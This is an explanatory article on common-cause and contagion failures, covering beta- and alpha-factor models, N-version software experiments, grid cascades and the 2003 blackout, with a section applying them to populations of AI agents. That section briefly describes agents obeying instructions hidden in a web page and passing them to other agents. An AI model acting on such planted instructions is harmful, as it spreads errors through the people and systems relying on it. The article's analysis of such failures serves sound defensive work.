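# Common-cause and contagion failures in networks and in populations of AI agents

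## What is the difference between a common-cause failure and a contagion failure?

In a common-cause failure, several parts of a system fail because one event or one shared weakness affects each of them directly. In a contagion failure, a part fails because another part failed first and the effect reached it through a link. Engineers have studied both for about fifty years, mostly in nuclear plants, aircraft and power grids, because both defeat the usual safety measure of installing spares. Economists study the same distinction in banks, and since 2025 researchers have studied it in groups of AI programs that work together.

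*Dependent Failures*, a set of lecture slides by Zio (2025), illustrates each with a well-known accident. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was a common-cause failure because one fire damaged cables that served many safety systems. The 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America was a cascade, a series of contagion failures in which each helps to trigger later ones. When one part of a grid goes offline, the remaining parts take on its load, which makes them more likely to fail too.

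Common-cause and contagion failures are both dependent failures. Two parts are independent if learning that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has failed. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, write the dangerous case as Pr(E1 | E2) > Pr(E1), meaning that part 1 is more likely to have failed if part 2 has. If two pumps are each out of action on 1% of days, both will be out on 0.01% of days if they are independent, but on as many as 1% of days if they are dependent.

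The inequality holds for both a fire and a chain of overloads, so a count of joint failures is not enough to determine which of them happened. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008), the notes for an aviation safety course, describes an airliner on which total loss of the three-channel electrical system was several hundred times as frequent as independence would imply. A designer could not tell from that figure alone what to change.

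Investigating a common-cause failure means finding what the parts have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which is the common property that exposes all the parts to it. If two pressure sensors both miss a dangerous rise because they were calibrated wrongly, the root cause is the wrong calibration, and the coupling factor is that both were calibrated by the same person or under the same written procedure. Other coupling factors on their list are design, software, installation staff, environment and physical location. The aviation course describes a test flight on which a stall-recovery system operated just after take-off, when it should have stayed idle. The microswitches in both of its channels were wrongly rigged, so the second channel gave no protection against the mistake.

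A contagion needs a seed failure, which is one that no earlier failure in the population caused, and a link through which it can spread. A link is anything that lets one part's failure change the state of another, such as a wire, a debt or a message. Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, in *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, call this a coupling path, which is easily confused with a coupling factor, a property that parts share. Identical pumps in separate buildings have a coupling factor but no path between them, while a pump and the computer it cools have a path but almost nothing in common. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, in *Failure dependence and cascading failures*, distinguish failures that damage a neighbour directly, as when one chemical tank explodes beside another, from failures that shift a load onto the surviving parts and wear them out faster.

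The size of a cascade depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If each failed part touches ten others, and each of those has a 5% chance of failing as a result, the ratio is 0.5. An initial failure then causes an average of half a further failure, which leads to another quarter, and so on, for an average total of two failures including the first. At a ratio of 0.9, the average total is ten. At 1 or above, only the population size or intervention limits the average total, although many cascades still end early by chance.

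### How the definitions vary

Rausand and Lundteigen remark that there is still no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure after almost five decades of analysis. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, says the term "means different things to different people" and defines it relative to the analyst's own model. Nuclear risk analysts model most of the dependencies they know about individually, and common-cause failures are the dependent failures left over. Under this definition, a faulty power supply is no longer a common cause once an analyst adds it to the model.

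The most important disagreement is over whether cascades count as common-cause failures. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates list them as one type. Zhao and colleagues quote a similar usage from the reliability researchers Levitin and Xing, who treat a "propagated failure" as a common-cause failure that begins in one element of the system and affects others. This broad usage is reasonable for a checklist of everything that can make failures dependent. Other engineers use a narrower definition. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive, requires the failures to be "first-in-line" and excludes any that result from a cascade. *Dependent Failure Analysis*, a chapter of a British defence manual, also lists cascades separately.

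The car industry's standard, ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), also distinguishes the two. It defines a common-cause failure as one that results "directly from a single specific event or root cause", and a cascading failure as the failure of one element that then causes another to fail. Chip designers who follow the standard test for the two separately. *Dependent Failure Analysis For Safety-Critical IP And SoCs*, by Chonnad, Iacob and Litovtchenko, explains that element B has "freedom from interference" if no failure of element A can make B fail. A and B are independent only if there is also no common root cause that could make both fail. For example, one faulty clock signal can stop both halves of a chip that passes the interference test.

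Even this standard does not separate the two kinds of failure sharply. A note in the 2011 edition said that cascading failures are not common-cause failures. In 2018 ISO replaced it with a note that a cascading failure may be a root cause of a common-cause failure. The change makes sense because the classification depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. On one flight that R.G.W. Cherry & Associates describe, the crew switched off every electrical generator because the frequency appeared to be out of tolerance. The generators were fine, but the single frequency meter that served all of them was broken. If the meter counts as part of the system, its failure spread to the generators through the crew. If the population is only the generators, they went down together from one outside cause. Both descriptions are valid, so anyone who classifies an incident has to state first which parts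 make up the population.

The narrow definitions are worth keeping, despite such cases, because the two kinds of failure have different remedies, and a single label for both would obscure which remedy is needed. According to *Safety barriers against common cause failure and cascading failure*, barriers against common causes remove what couples the components, while barriers against cascades interrupt the paths between them.

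### AI agents and what they share

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads some text and produces more text, which may include a command to search the web, edit a file or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer version. This repeats until the task is finished. The text the agent is working from at any moment is called its context, and it consists of the agent's instructions, messages from people and other agents, the files it has opened, and a record of its earlier steps. Two agents on the same model usually differ only in their contexts, their tools and a little randomness in how the model picks words.

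Agents can share many coupling factors. The most obvious is the model. A hundred agents can run on the same file of numbers, so the engineering comparison understates the problem, since even two pumps from one factory wear out separately. A population whose members use the same model, or very similar models or strategies, is a monoculture. Agents may also share a prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context), and one ambiguous sentence in it can mislead all of them. If they use the same tools, a faulty calculator can give every agent the same wrong sum. They may also share data or infrastructure, such as servers, passwords and the monitoring system meant to catch their errors. Messages between agents are links. A folder that every agent can read and write is both a coupling factor and a link, which is one reason agents are hard to classify.

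### Two worlds with the same record

Imagine 100 agents that process invoices for one company. In world A, they all run on a model with the same flaw. On 1% of days, something such as an unusual date format triggers the flaw and all 100 fail. No agent influences any other. In world B, the agents share no flaw, and each has a 0.0001 probability of failing on its own on a given day. But they pass work to one another, and any failure spreads to all the others before evening.

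In world B, the chance that none of the 100 agents starts a failure on a given day is 0.9999^100, or about 0.99005. So on about 0.995% of days at least one agent does, and then all of them fail. The company's daily log looks the same in either world. Over 1,000 days, it shows roughly 990 days with no failures and ten with 100, and any two agents always fail on the same days. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 0.995% would take millions of days of data, and even then the rate wouldn't show which world the company is in, because nobody knows in advance how often the trigger in world A occurs.

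The company now tries some remedies. The table gives the average share of days on which an agent fails.

| Change | World A (shared flaw) | World B (spreading failure) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.995% |
| Cut every link between agents | 1% | 0.01% |
| Give half the agents another model; failures still pass between models | 0.5% | 0.995% |
| Give half the agents another model; failures cannot pass between models | 0.5% | 0.5% |

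Cutting the links has no effect in world A. In world B, it lowers each agent's failure rate about a hundredfold. Accidents still happen on about one day in a hundred, but each now disables one agent instead of all of them.

Switching half the agents to a new model halves the damage in world A, provided that the new model lacks the flaw. In world B, the switch has no effect if the new model has accidents at the same rate and is just as receptive to other agents' errors. A new model that never started a failure would halve the number of seeds, and so the damage, but this would be due to its reliability rather than to variety. In the last row, damage falls in both worlds, but in world B the reduction comes from the wall between the two groups of 50, which would work equally well if both groups ran the same model. Dividing a population into groups between which failures cannot pass is called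 segmentation.

A log with the time of each failure would help, since in world B one agent should fail first and the others after it, but the order of failures isn't conclusive. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that some common-cause failures happen over a period of time, when heat or vibration wears down several components at different speeds, and a fast contagion can look simultaneous. Statistical tests for telling the two apart have to account for both possibilities.

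### Mixed cases

Real populations of agents can have both a shared weakness and a way for failures to spread between agents. Suppose a model tends to obey instructions hidden in documents. One agent opens a web page containing such instructions and copies them into a report for other agents. Those agents' model has the same weakness, so they obey the instructions too. This is contagion, because each later agent fails through a message from an earlier one, but the shared weakness lets the failure spread.

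Suppose each report goes to eight colleagues, and an agent on the weak model acts on the hidden text half the time. The adoption probability, which is the chance that an agent exposed to another's error or unsafe plan acts on it, is then 0.5. If every agent runs on the weak model, the branching ratio is 8 × 0.5 = 4. Moving half the agents, picked at random, to a model that ignores hidden instructions lowers the ratio to 2, which still permits a large cascade. The ratio drops below 1 only when fewer than a quarter of the agents run on the weak model. So changing the model can stop a contagion, which it could not do in world B, but switching only some of the agents may help much less than it would against a plain shared flaw.

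The other mixed case is shared-environment coupling, where the influence passes through something that all members read and change. For example, an agent saves a wrong exchange rate in a shared table, and the next morning thirty other agents read it and misprice their orders. The agents exchanged no messages, so cutting the message channels would not have prevented the errors, but the thirty failures still came from another agent's failure. If an outside supplier had delivered the wrong rate, the same thirty errors would have been a common-cause failure. The two cases differ only in who wrote the rate, so a company needs a history of changes to the table to tell them apart.

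Losses that spread through market prices are even harder to classify. Each agent may sell a little because the price has dropped, and each sale lowers the price a little more for the others. The losses can be large without any agent having malfunctioned, in which case there is no seed failure.

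## How do engineers estimate the chance that redundant parts fail together?

On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 with 172 people aboard lost all three engines over the sea between Miami and the Bahamas. The *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, traces the loss to maintenance done a few hours earlier. Two mechanics had replaced a magnetic plug in each engine's oil line. These plugs collect metal particles so that technicians can spot wear. None of the new plugs had its sealing rings, so each engine began to leak oil as soon as it started.

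About 20 minutes after take-off, the oil pressure in the centre engine dropped, and the crew shut it down and turned back. Eight minutes later, the gauges showed no oil in any of the three engines. The captain put the odds at "one in millions" and suspected the gauges, so the flight engineer asked the ground whether the gauges shared a power supply. They did, but it was working. The crew was right to look for a common cause, but it wasn't in the gauges. The other two engines then stopped, five minutes apart. The aircraft glided down to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the centre engine and flew to Miami.

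The captain's estimate was too high if the engines failed independently. In early 1983 Eastern's engines of this type were shutting down in flight about 0.5 times per 1,000 engine-hours, so each engine had a 0.0005 chance of stopping on a one-hour flight. All three would then stop on 0.0005³ of flights, or one in eight billion. The maintenance records give an even smaller chance. The airline had changed more than 100,000 plugs since October 1981, and the NTSB lists 12 earlier incidents with plugs or seals, none of which disabled more than one engine on an aircraft. That is roughly one bad change in 10,000. If bad changes were independent, three on the same aircraft on the same night should happen once in a trillion visits, but it happened at Eastern after some tens of thousands.

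Multiplying the chances of three separate mistakes underestimates the risk because the mistakes had shared causes. The mechanics normally took plugs with the seals already on from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three plugs without seals from the stockroom, fitted two and gave the third to his colleague. Both trusted the tag that marked the part as serviceable. They then cranked each engine for about ten seconds to check for leaks, but a leak takes about 20 seconds to show. Having a second mechanic gave no protection, since he had the same habits and a plug from the same shelf. Once the first plug lacked its seals, the chance that the others did too was close to 1.

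In 1981, after several engines failed in flight, the engine's maker had recommended more frequent plug checks as a precaution. Eastern went from checking about every 90 flight-hours to every 22, so the same people opened all three oil systems more often.

### The beta factor

Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, which was presented to a conference the following year, offered a simple correction. Take the failures of any one part and suppose that a fraction β of them come from causes that disable every part in the group. The remaining failures strike each part independently. If a part fails on a fraction Q of demands, the chance that all n parts fail is approximately

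βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

The first term is the chance of failure from a shared cause, and the second is the chance that the parts fail together by coincidence. Suppose a pump fails to start on 1% of demands and β is 0.1. The shared-cause term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%. For two pumps, the coincidence term is 0.009² = 0.0081%, so both fail on about 0.108% of demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of demands. The table shows the same calculation for more pumps and a smaller β.

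| Pumps installed | All fail, if independent | All fail, β = 0.1 | All fail, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% | 0.0198% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 0.0101% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% | 0.0100% |

With β at 0.1, adding a third pump removes about 7% of the remaining risk, compared with 99% if the pumps failed independently. A fourth removes almost nothing, because the system's failure probability cannot fall below βQ, however many pumps are added. Halving β cuts the failure probability with two pumps from 0.108% to about 0.059%. After the second pump, money is usually better spent on finding out what the pumps have in common.

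Ignoring even a small β can make an estimate far too low. In *The Danger of Common Cause Failure*, O'Connor considers two emergency generators that each fail to start on 0.49% of demands. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0024% of demands. Published data suggest that a shared cause disables both on 0.0155% of demands, or about 3% of each generator's failures. Including that shared cause makes the chance of losing both 7.4 times as high as the estimate that assumes independence.

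Engineers still use the beta-factor model because it needs only one number, and IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, continues to suggest it. Its weakness is that it assumes a shared cause always disables every redundant part, when often only some of them fail. For example, dirty water may clog two pumps out of four.

### Partial failures and shocks

The alpha-factor model drops that assumption and sorts failure events by how many parts each one disabled. In a group of m parts, α₁ is the fraction of events that disabled exactly one part, α₂ is the fraction that disabled exactly two, and so on up to αₘ. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh describe the model as one of the most widely adopted.

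In a hypothetical set of 100 failure events at plants with three pumps each, 95 events stopped one pump, three stopped two and two stopped all three, so the alphas are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The events add up to 107 pump failures, six of them in pairs and six in triples. If each pump fails on 1% of demands, triple failures account for 6/107 of that 1%, so a shared cause stops all three pumps on 0.056% of demands. Pair failures account for another 0.056% of demands for each pump. Each pair failure involves two of the three pumps, so exactly two stop together on 3 × 0.056% / 2, or 0.084%, of demands.

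A beta-factor analysis of the same records would lump double and triple failures together, giving a β of 12/107 and a 0.112% chance per demand that all three pumps fail, twice the alpha-factor estimate. But the beta-factor model isn't always cautious. For a plant that needs two of its three pumps, the estimated chance of losing at least two, including by coincidence, is 0.136% with the beta factor and about 0.164% with the alpha factors.

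Shock models start with the events that cause parts to fail. In the most general version, published by Marshall and Olkin in 1967, each subset of parts has its own stream of random shocks, and a shock disables exactly the parts in its subset. Each subset needs its own shock rate, so three parts require seven rates and ten parts require 1,023, which no database could supply. The beta-factor model is a special case that keeps only the shocks that hit a single part or the whole group. In *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, Apostolakis (1975) used constant-rate shocks to show that joint failures could be orders of magnitude more likely than if the parts failed independently.

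*Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* deals with a compromise that the reliability analyst W. E. Vesely proposed. Each part fails on its own at a constant rate. Occasional shocks also reach the whole group, and each part independently has a probability p of failing from a shock. Suppose a station with four pumps gets one shock a year, and p is 0.3. At least two pumps fail in 35% of shocks, or about once in three years. All four fail in 0.8% of shocks (0.3⁴), or about once in 123 years. With a fifth pump, all five would fail about once in 412 years. In this model each added pump makes total failure rarer, which contradicts the table above.

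The two models assume different kinds of shock. Vesely's is better for a shock like a voltage surge, which some pumps survive by luck. Later versions of the Vesely model add a separate class of "lethal" shocks for causes that disable every pump, such as a procedure that leaves the seals off every plug. Shocks that disable nothing leave no record, so the analyst has to infer how many there were. With four pumps and p at 0.3, they make up about 24% of all shocks.

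### Where the numbers come from

Most of the data come from nuclear plants, which must report equipment failures. O'Connor lists the four criteria that NUREG/CR-5485, the US guidelines on modelling common-cause failures, uses to decide whether an event counts as one: at least two parts fail or are degraded, they do so close enough in time to put the safety function in doubt, they share a single cause and coupling mechanism, and the failures lie within the parts themselves. Analysts read each plant's report and decide how many parts the event disabled. If the report is unclear, they divide the event between the possibilities, for example by counting it as 0.7 of a single failure and 0.3 of a double failure. An international database, ICDE, pools events from several countries.

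*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the current US estimates. For pairs of motor-driven pumps, α₂ for failure to start is 1.07%, meaning that both pumps fail in roughly one failure event in 93. This corresponds to a β of about 0.02, a fifth of the value in the worked example above. α₂ varies with the cause of failure. It is 3.47% for environmental causes, 1.94% for human causes and 1.52% for design failures.

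Plant operators had asked for separate estimates by cause. They argued that when a regulator judges how serious a lapse was, it should not apply the odds for bad maintenance to a plant whose pump overheated. The argument is fair, but Ma and colleagues found two problems with acting on it. The database's cause categories often don't match the lapse under review, and estimating each cause separately means pooling data from different types of equipment. Equipment type matters a lot, since the starting alpha factors for water strainers are two to three times the generic ones, while those for pumps are well below them. For now, Ma and colleagues prefer to separate the data by component type rather than by cause.

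Estimation is also getting harder because common-cause events are becoming rarer. US nuclear plants recorded 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Complete failures, in which every part in the group failed, fell from five a year to one every two years. For some parts there is almost no data. For example, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, report that only five US plants have two or more turbine-driven pumps in their auxiliary feedwater systems. Over 15 years those pumps had no common-cause events and at most one independent failure, so the published parameters are little more than the analysts' starting assumptions. The first edition also included plants with only one such pump, even though a common-cause failure requires at least two.

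One reason to pool unlike events anyway is that, as O'Connor points out, the same common-cause event is unlikely to happen twice. Eastern, for example, rewrote its procedure within two weeks of the accident and had no more shutdowns from badly fitted plugs up to the time of the NTSB's report. A β for jet engines is therefore a forecast that other shared mistakes will occur at about the same rate as in the past.

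### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software makes the problem sharper. Two copies of a program contain the same faults, so for identical copies on identical inputs, β is 1.

The obvious remedy is to have separate teams write the program from the same specification without conferring, and have the finished system take a majority vote of their programs' outputs. Researchers proposed this method, called N-version programming, in 1978, but its cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports renewed interest now that language models write programs cheaply, although these models can share errors too.

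Early estimates of the benefit of redundant software assumed that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use.

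Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on about 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Several students had mishandled the same geometric special cases, such as three points in a straight line. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

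Supporters of N-version programming, including the group at the University of California, Los Angeles that had developed it, objected that students working on a small problem, without the development rules the method called for, were not a fair test of it. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never said that the method was useless. Their data show that it did help, since two or more programs in a trio failed about 19 times less often than a single program did, averaged over every possible trio of the 27. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

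A larger trial by Eckhardt, Knight and others weakened the objection about students. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) used 20 versions of an aerospace program from four universities, and again the versions failed together more often than independence allowed. Whether a gain of around 19-fold justifies the cost is less clear. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that it does, because no known way of improving a single program gives as large a gain. His argument depends on the gain lasting as programs get better, and it may shrink if the faults that survive careful work are the ones everybody makes.

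Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical amount of testing could show that a particular set of programs fails independently at the reliability levels aviation needs. A target of one failure in a billion hours means one failure in about 114,000 years of operation. Multiplying the measured failure rates of two ordinary programs is a valid alternative to testing for that long only if the programs fail independently, and checking that to the required precision takes just as long.

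### Why separate work doesn't give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that independently written programs can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a program picked at random from all those that programmers might have written fails on x. Inputs arrive at random, as in real use. The chance that one program fails is the average difficulty, E[θ]. Now pick a second program independently of the first. On a given input x, the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), because nothing connects the two programs. The chance that both fail in use is the average of that over all inputs, E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

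P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the chance that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance in difficulty is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than this, by an amount equal to the variance.

Suppose no program fails on 99% of inputs, and each program has a 0.1 chance of failing on the other 1%. A single program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or 100 in a million, because the first program fails only on hard inputs, where the second program's chance of failing is 0.1 rather than 0.001. This is still a tenth of the rate for two copies of the same program, which would fail together on 1,000 inputs in a million.

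The students' programs fit the pattern. A randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The square of the average failure rate is only about 0.5 in a million, so nearly all of the joint failures come from the variance term. The mathematics is close to that of Vesely's shocks. A hard input is a shock that reaches every program, and θ is the chance that each program fails on it.

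Eckhardt and Lee also worked out when several versions are more reliable than one. If a single program fails on a given input with probability θ, a majority vote of three fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. When θ is 0.1, the vote fails with probability 0.028, but when θ is 0.8, it fails with probability 0.896. Voting therefore makes failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong.

The model takes all the programs from one population. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), asked what happens if the two come from different ones, say because the teams must use different algorithms. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

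E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Covariance measures whether inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and unlike variance it can be negative. In the example above, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for method A and a different 1% are hard for method B. The two programs then never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the programs fail together on 50 inputs in a million, half the figure for two programs written by the same method.

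A mixed pair is at least as good as the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. This follows because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, so E[θ_A θ_B] is never more than the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. The mixed pair may still be worse than the better of those two pairs, so variety alone is not a good reason to replace a good method with a bad one.

In practice, nobody knows the covariance in advance. Two teams using different programming languages may find the same inputs hard, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself. If the specification is wrong, θ is close to 1 for any method that follows it faithfully.

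### The missing order of events

Every model in this section counts how many parts failed but doesn't represent which part failed first or how its failure affected the others. These models treat the parts as interchangeable and the cause of failure as something outside the group.

An analyst who fitted the alpha-factor model to the log of the 100 invoice agents would set α₁₀₀ to 1 and every other alpha to zero in both world A and world B. The analyst therefore could not tell which company needed its links cut.

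The nuclear database is slightly ambiguous in the same way. One of its cause codes is "state of another component", and Ma and colleagues give the example of a diesel generator that failed because its storage tanks had no fuel. They classify this cause as "other", but if the boundary were drawn more widely, it would count as a failure passing from one part to the next.

In the Eastern accident, too, the count leaves out what saved the aircraft. A database would record three engines lost out of three, but the crew was able to restart the centre engine because they had shut it down at the first sign of trouble, before its bearings were destroyed. The first shutdown may also have hurt the other two engines, because it led the crew to turn back and climb. The NTSB considered whether climb power had made those engines lose oil faster, but could not determine the answer.

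## How does one failure spread through a power grid?

When a transmission line fails, the power it was carrying moves almost instantly to other lines. The power divides among the available paths according to their impedance, which is how strongly each path opposes alternating current. A path with half the impedance carries twice the power. A line carrying too much power heats up, expands and sags. If it touches something, or if its current stays too high, a protective relay, which measures the line's current and voltage, opens the circuit breakers and disconnects the line, which engineers call a trip. The trip saves the line from damage, but its power moves to the remaining lines, and one of those may overload in turn.

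Suppose a city draws 900 megawatts (MW) from a distant power station over three lines with equal impedance. Lines A and C can each carry 500 MW, and line B can carry 440 MW. Lightning then strikes line A.

| | Line A (limit 500) | Line B (limit 440) | Line C (limit 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines working | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| After A trips | 0 | 450, overloaded | 450 |
| After B trips | 0 | 0 | 900, overloaded |
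| After C trips | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the first trip, B and C together could carry 940 MW, which is more than the city needs. But the flow splits evenly because their impedances are equal, so B is overloaded by 10 MW while C has 50 MW to spare.

If the city had been drawing 880 MW, B would have carried exactly 440 MW and no more lines would have failed. How many further failures one failure causes therefore depends on how heavily the grid is loaded. This is also why operators cut off some customers in an emergency, which they call load shedding. Shedding 20 MW before B trips keeps the other 880 MW supplied, but after B has tripped, they would have to shed 400 MW to keep line C in service.

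Cutting links worked for the invoice agents in world B, but it is riskier in a power grid because every line removed adds to the load on the others. Operators can safely split a grid only if each part has enough generation of its own. Their main defence, which the three-line grid lacks, is to keep enough spare capacity that the loss of any one line or generator overloads nothing else.

### Spare capacity and the shape of the network

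Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, built a simple model of the same process for networks with thousands of nodes, such as power stations. One unit of power travels between every pair of nodes along the shortest path, and the load L on a node is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Each node's capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where L is the load before anything fails and α is the spare capacity. A node with an α of 0.2 can take 20% more than its normal load. To simulate a cascade, Motter and Lai removed one node, recalculated all the shortest paths, removed every node whose load now exceeded its capacity, and repeated this until nothing was overloaded.

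If one of n identical parallel lines fails, the load on each of the others rises by a fraction 1/(n − 1), so three lines need an α of at least 0.5, while eleven need only 0.1. Uneven networks are harder to protect. If a node with a load of 1,000 fails and its neighbours each have a load of 10, even an α of 1 lets each neighbour take on only 10 more, so it would take 100 neighbours to absorb the load.

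In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, a few of which had very many links, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes disabled or cut off more than 60% of the network when α was 0.2. When α was 1, the loss was still more than 20%. Removing a random node usually did little damage, since most nodes carried little load. When every node had exactly three links, there were no cascades, even with an α of 0.05.

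Motter and Lai also ran the model on a map of the western US grid, with 4,941 nodes. Losing one heavily loaded node could leave less than half the network connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. Losing one of the nodes with the most links did not set off a large cascade.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that power takes the shortest path. In the three-line example, it would send all 900 MW down whichever line was slightly shorter, but real power uses all three. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) subjected power networks to random failures and deliberate attacks. They compared the size of the resulting blackouts with two measures based only on the network's shape, the length of paths and the loss of connections, and concluded that judging vulnerability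 by shape alone can mislead. Motter and Lai's model is better than a static map because loads move when a node fails, but it still calculates those loads from the network's shape, so a planner who relied on it might reinforce the wrong substation.

### What outage records show

Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, avoided modelling assumptions by using 14 years of records from one North American utility. They grouped the 10,942 automatic line outages in those records into cascades and generations by timing alone. A gap of an hour or more between outages started a new cascade, and within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute started a new generation. This gave 6,687 cascades, 84% of which ended with the first generation.

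When outages continued, they seldom moved to a neighbouring line. In 23% of steps the same line failed again, in 17% a neighbouring line failed, and in the other 60% the next outage was further away. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) describes the same pattern using a map of which lines affect which others. Outages spread between neighbours on that map, which differs from the map of the physical wires.

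Dobson and colleagues also compared the records with a simulation that calculates power flows. The simulation reproduced the long jumps well but produced too few short ones. They suggest improving how it models parallel lines and relays with hidden faults.

The average propagation in the records, or branching ratio, was 0.28, so an initial outage led to about 0.4 further outages on average. The ratio varied widely.

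| Steps after the first outages | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages | 7,911 | 1,347 | 497 | 272 | 170 | 114 |
| Ratio to the previous step | – | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

If the ratio stayed constant at 0.28, the expected number of outages at the tenth step would be about 0.02, but the records contain 40. Someone who used the average to estimate the risk of a long cascade would wrongly conclude that long cascades almost never happen.

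The ratio could plausibly rise because each lost line leaves the grid weaker, as in the three-line example, or because long cascades mostly come from days when conditions were bad from the start, such as when storms kept knocking out lines. Sorting outages into cascades by time can't separate those with a common cause, such as a storm, from those caused by load shifts, so ten lines blown down within an hour count as one cascade.

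Dobson and colleagues ruled out coincidence as the main explanation. When they gave the same outages random times, the ratio fell from 0.28 to 0.08. They also estimated that only about 6% of the outages after the first in each cascade were independent. The original ratio therefore mostly reflects dependent failures, but these include both common-cause failures and contagion, so the part due to contagion is probably below 0.28.

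Some lines matter much more than others. In *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), Yang, Nishikawa and Motter studied which lines tend to fail in the same cascades, using the Texas grid as an example. They found groups of these "co-susceptible" lines that were often surprisingly large. Lines in a group can be far apart, because rerouted power may overload a line a long way from the earlier failures. In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (2018), the same researchers found that a small set of vulnerable lines determines the large cascades. A utility with a limited budget could therefore focus on those lines, if it can identify them.

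### Networks that depend on each other

A power grid needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev and colleagues, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), modelled two networks that depend on each other in this way. In the simplest version, each node needs one particular partner in the other network and a connection to the main part of its own network. If some power stations fail, the servers they supply fail too. Losing those servers cuts others off from their network, and the power stations that depend on them shut down. Failures continue to pass between the two networks until no more nodes fail.

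Suppose the links in each network are random, with an average of four per node. A very large network of this kind, on its own, keeps a connected core until 75% of its nodes have failed, but a coupled pair collapses after one network loses about 39% of its nodes. The collapse is abrupt, with about 31% of the nodes still working just before that point and almost none just after it. Having a few very well-connected nodes helps a single network survive random failures but makes coupled networks more fragile.

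Real systems usually depend on each other less tightly than this, because control centres have batteries and their staff have telephones. In Ohio in 2003, however, the operators didn't understand what was happening even though their telephones worked.

### August 2003: trees, alarms and relays

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traced its start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost three large lines between 15:05 and 15:42. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits, but each failed because it touched a tree that had grown into the space meant to be clear beneath it.

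These failures had a common cause. The coupling factors were a tree-clearing schedule that covered each line only once every five years and a hot afternoon with little wind to cool the wires. The clearest evidence comes from Star–South Canton, the third line to fail. It first touched a tree at 14:27, while carrying less than 55% of its emergency limit, and reconnected automatically. That was 38 minutes before FirstEnergy lost the first of the three lines, so the failure of the other two lines can't have caused the contact.

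Contagion already played some part, though. When the first line failed, most of its power moved to the second, Hanna–Juniper, which grew hotter, sagged further and hit another tree. The Task Force considered the height of the trees more important than the sagging.

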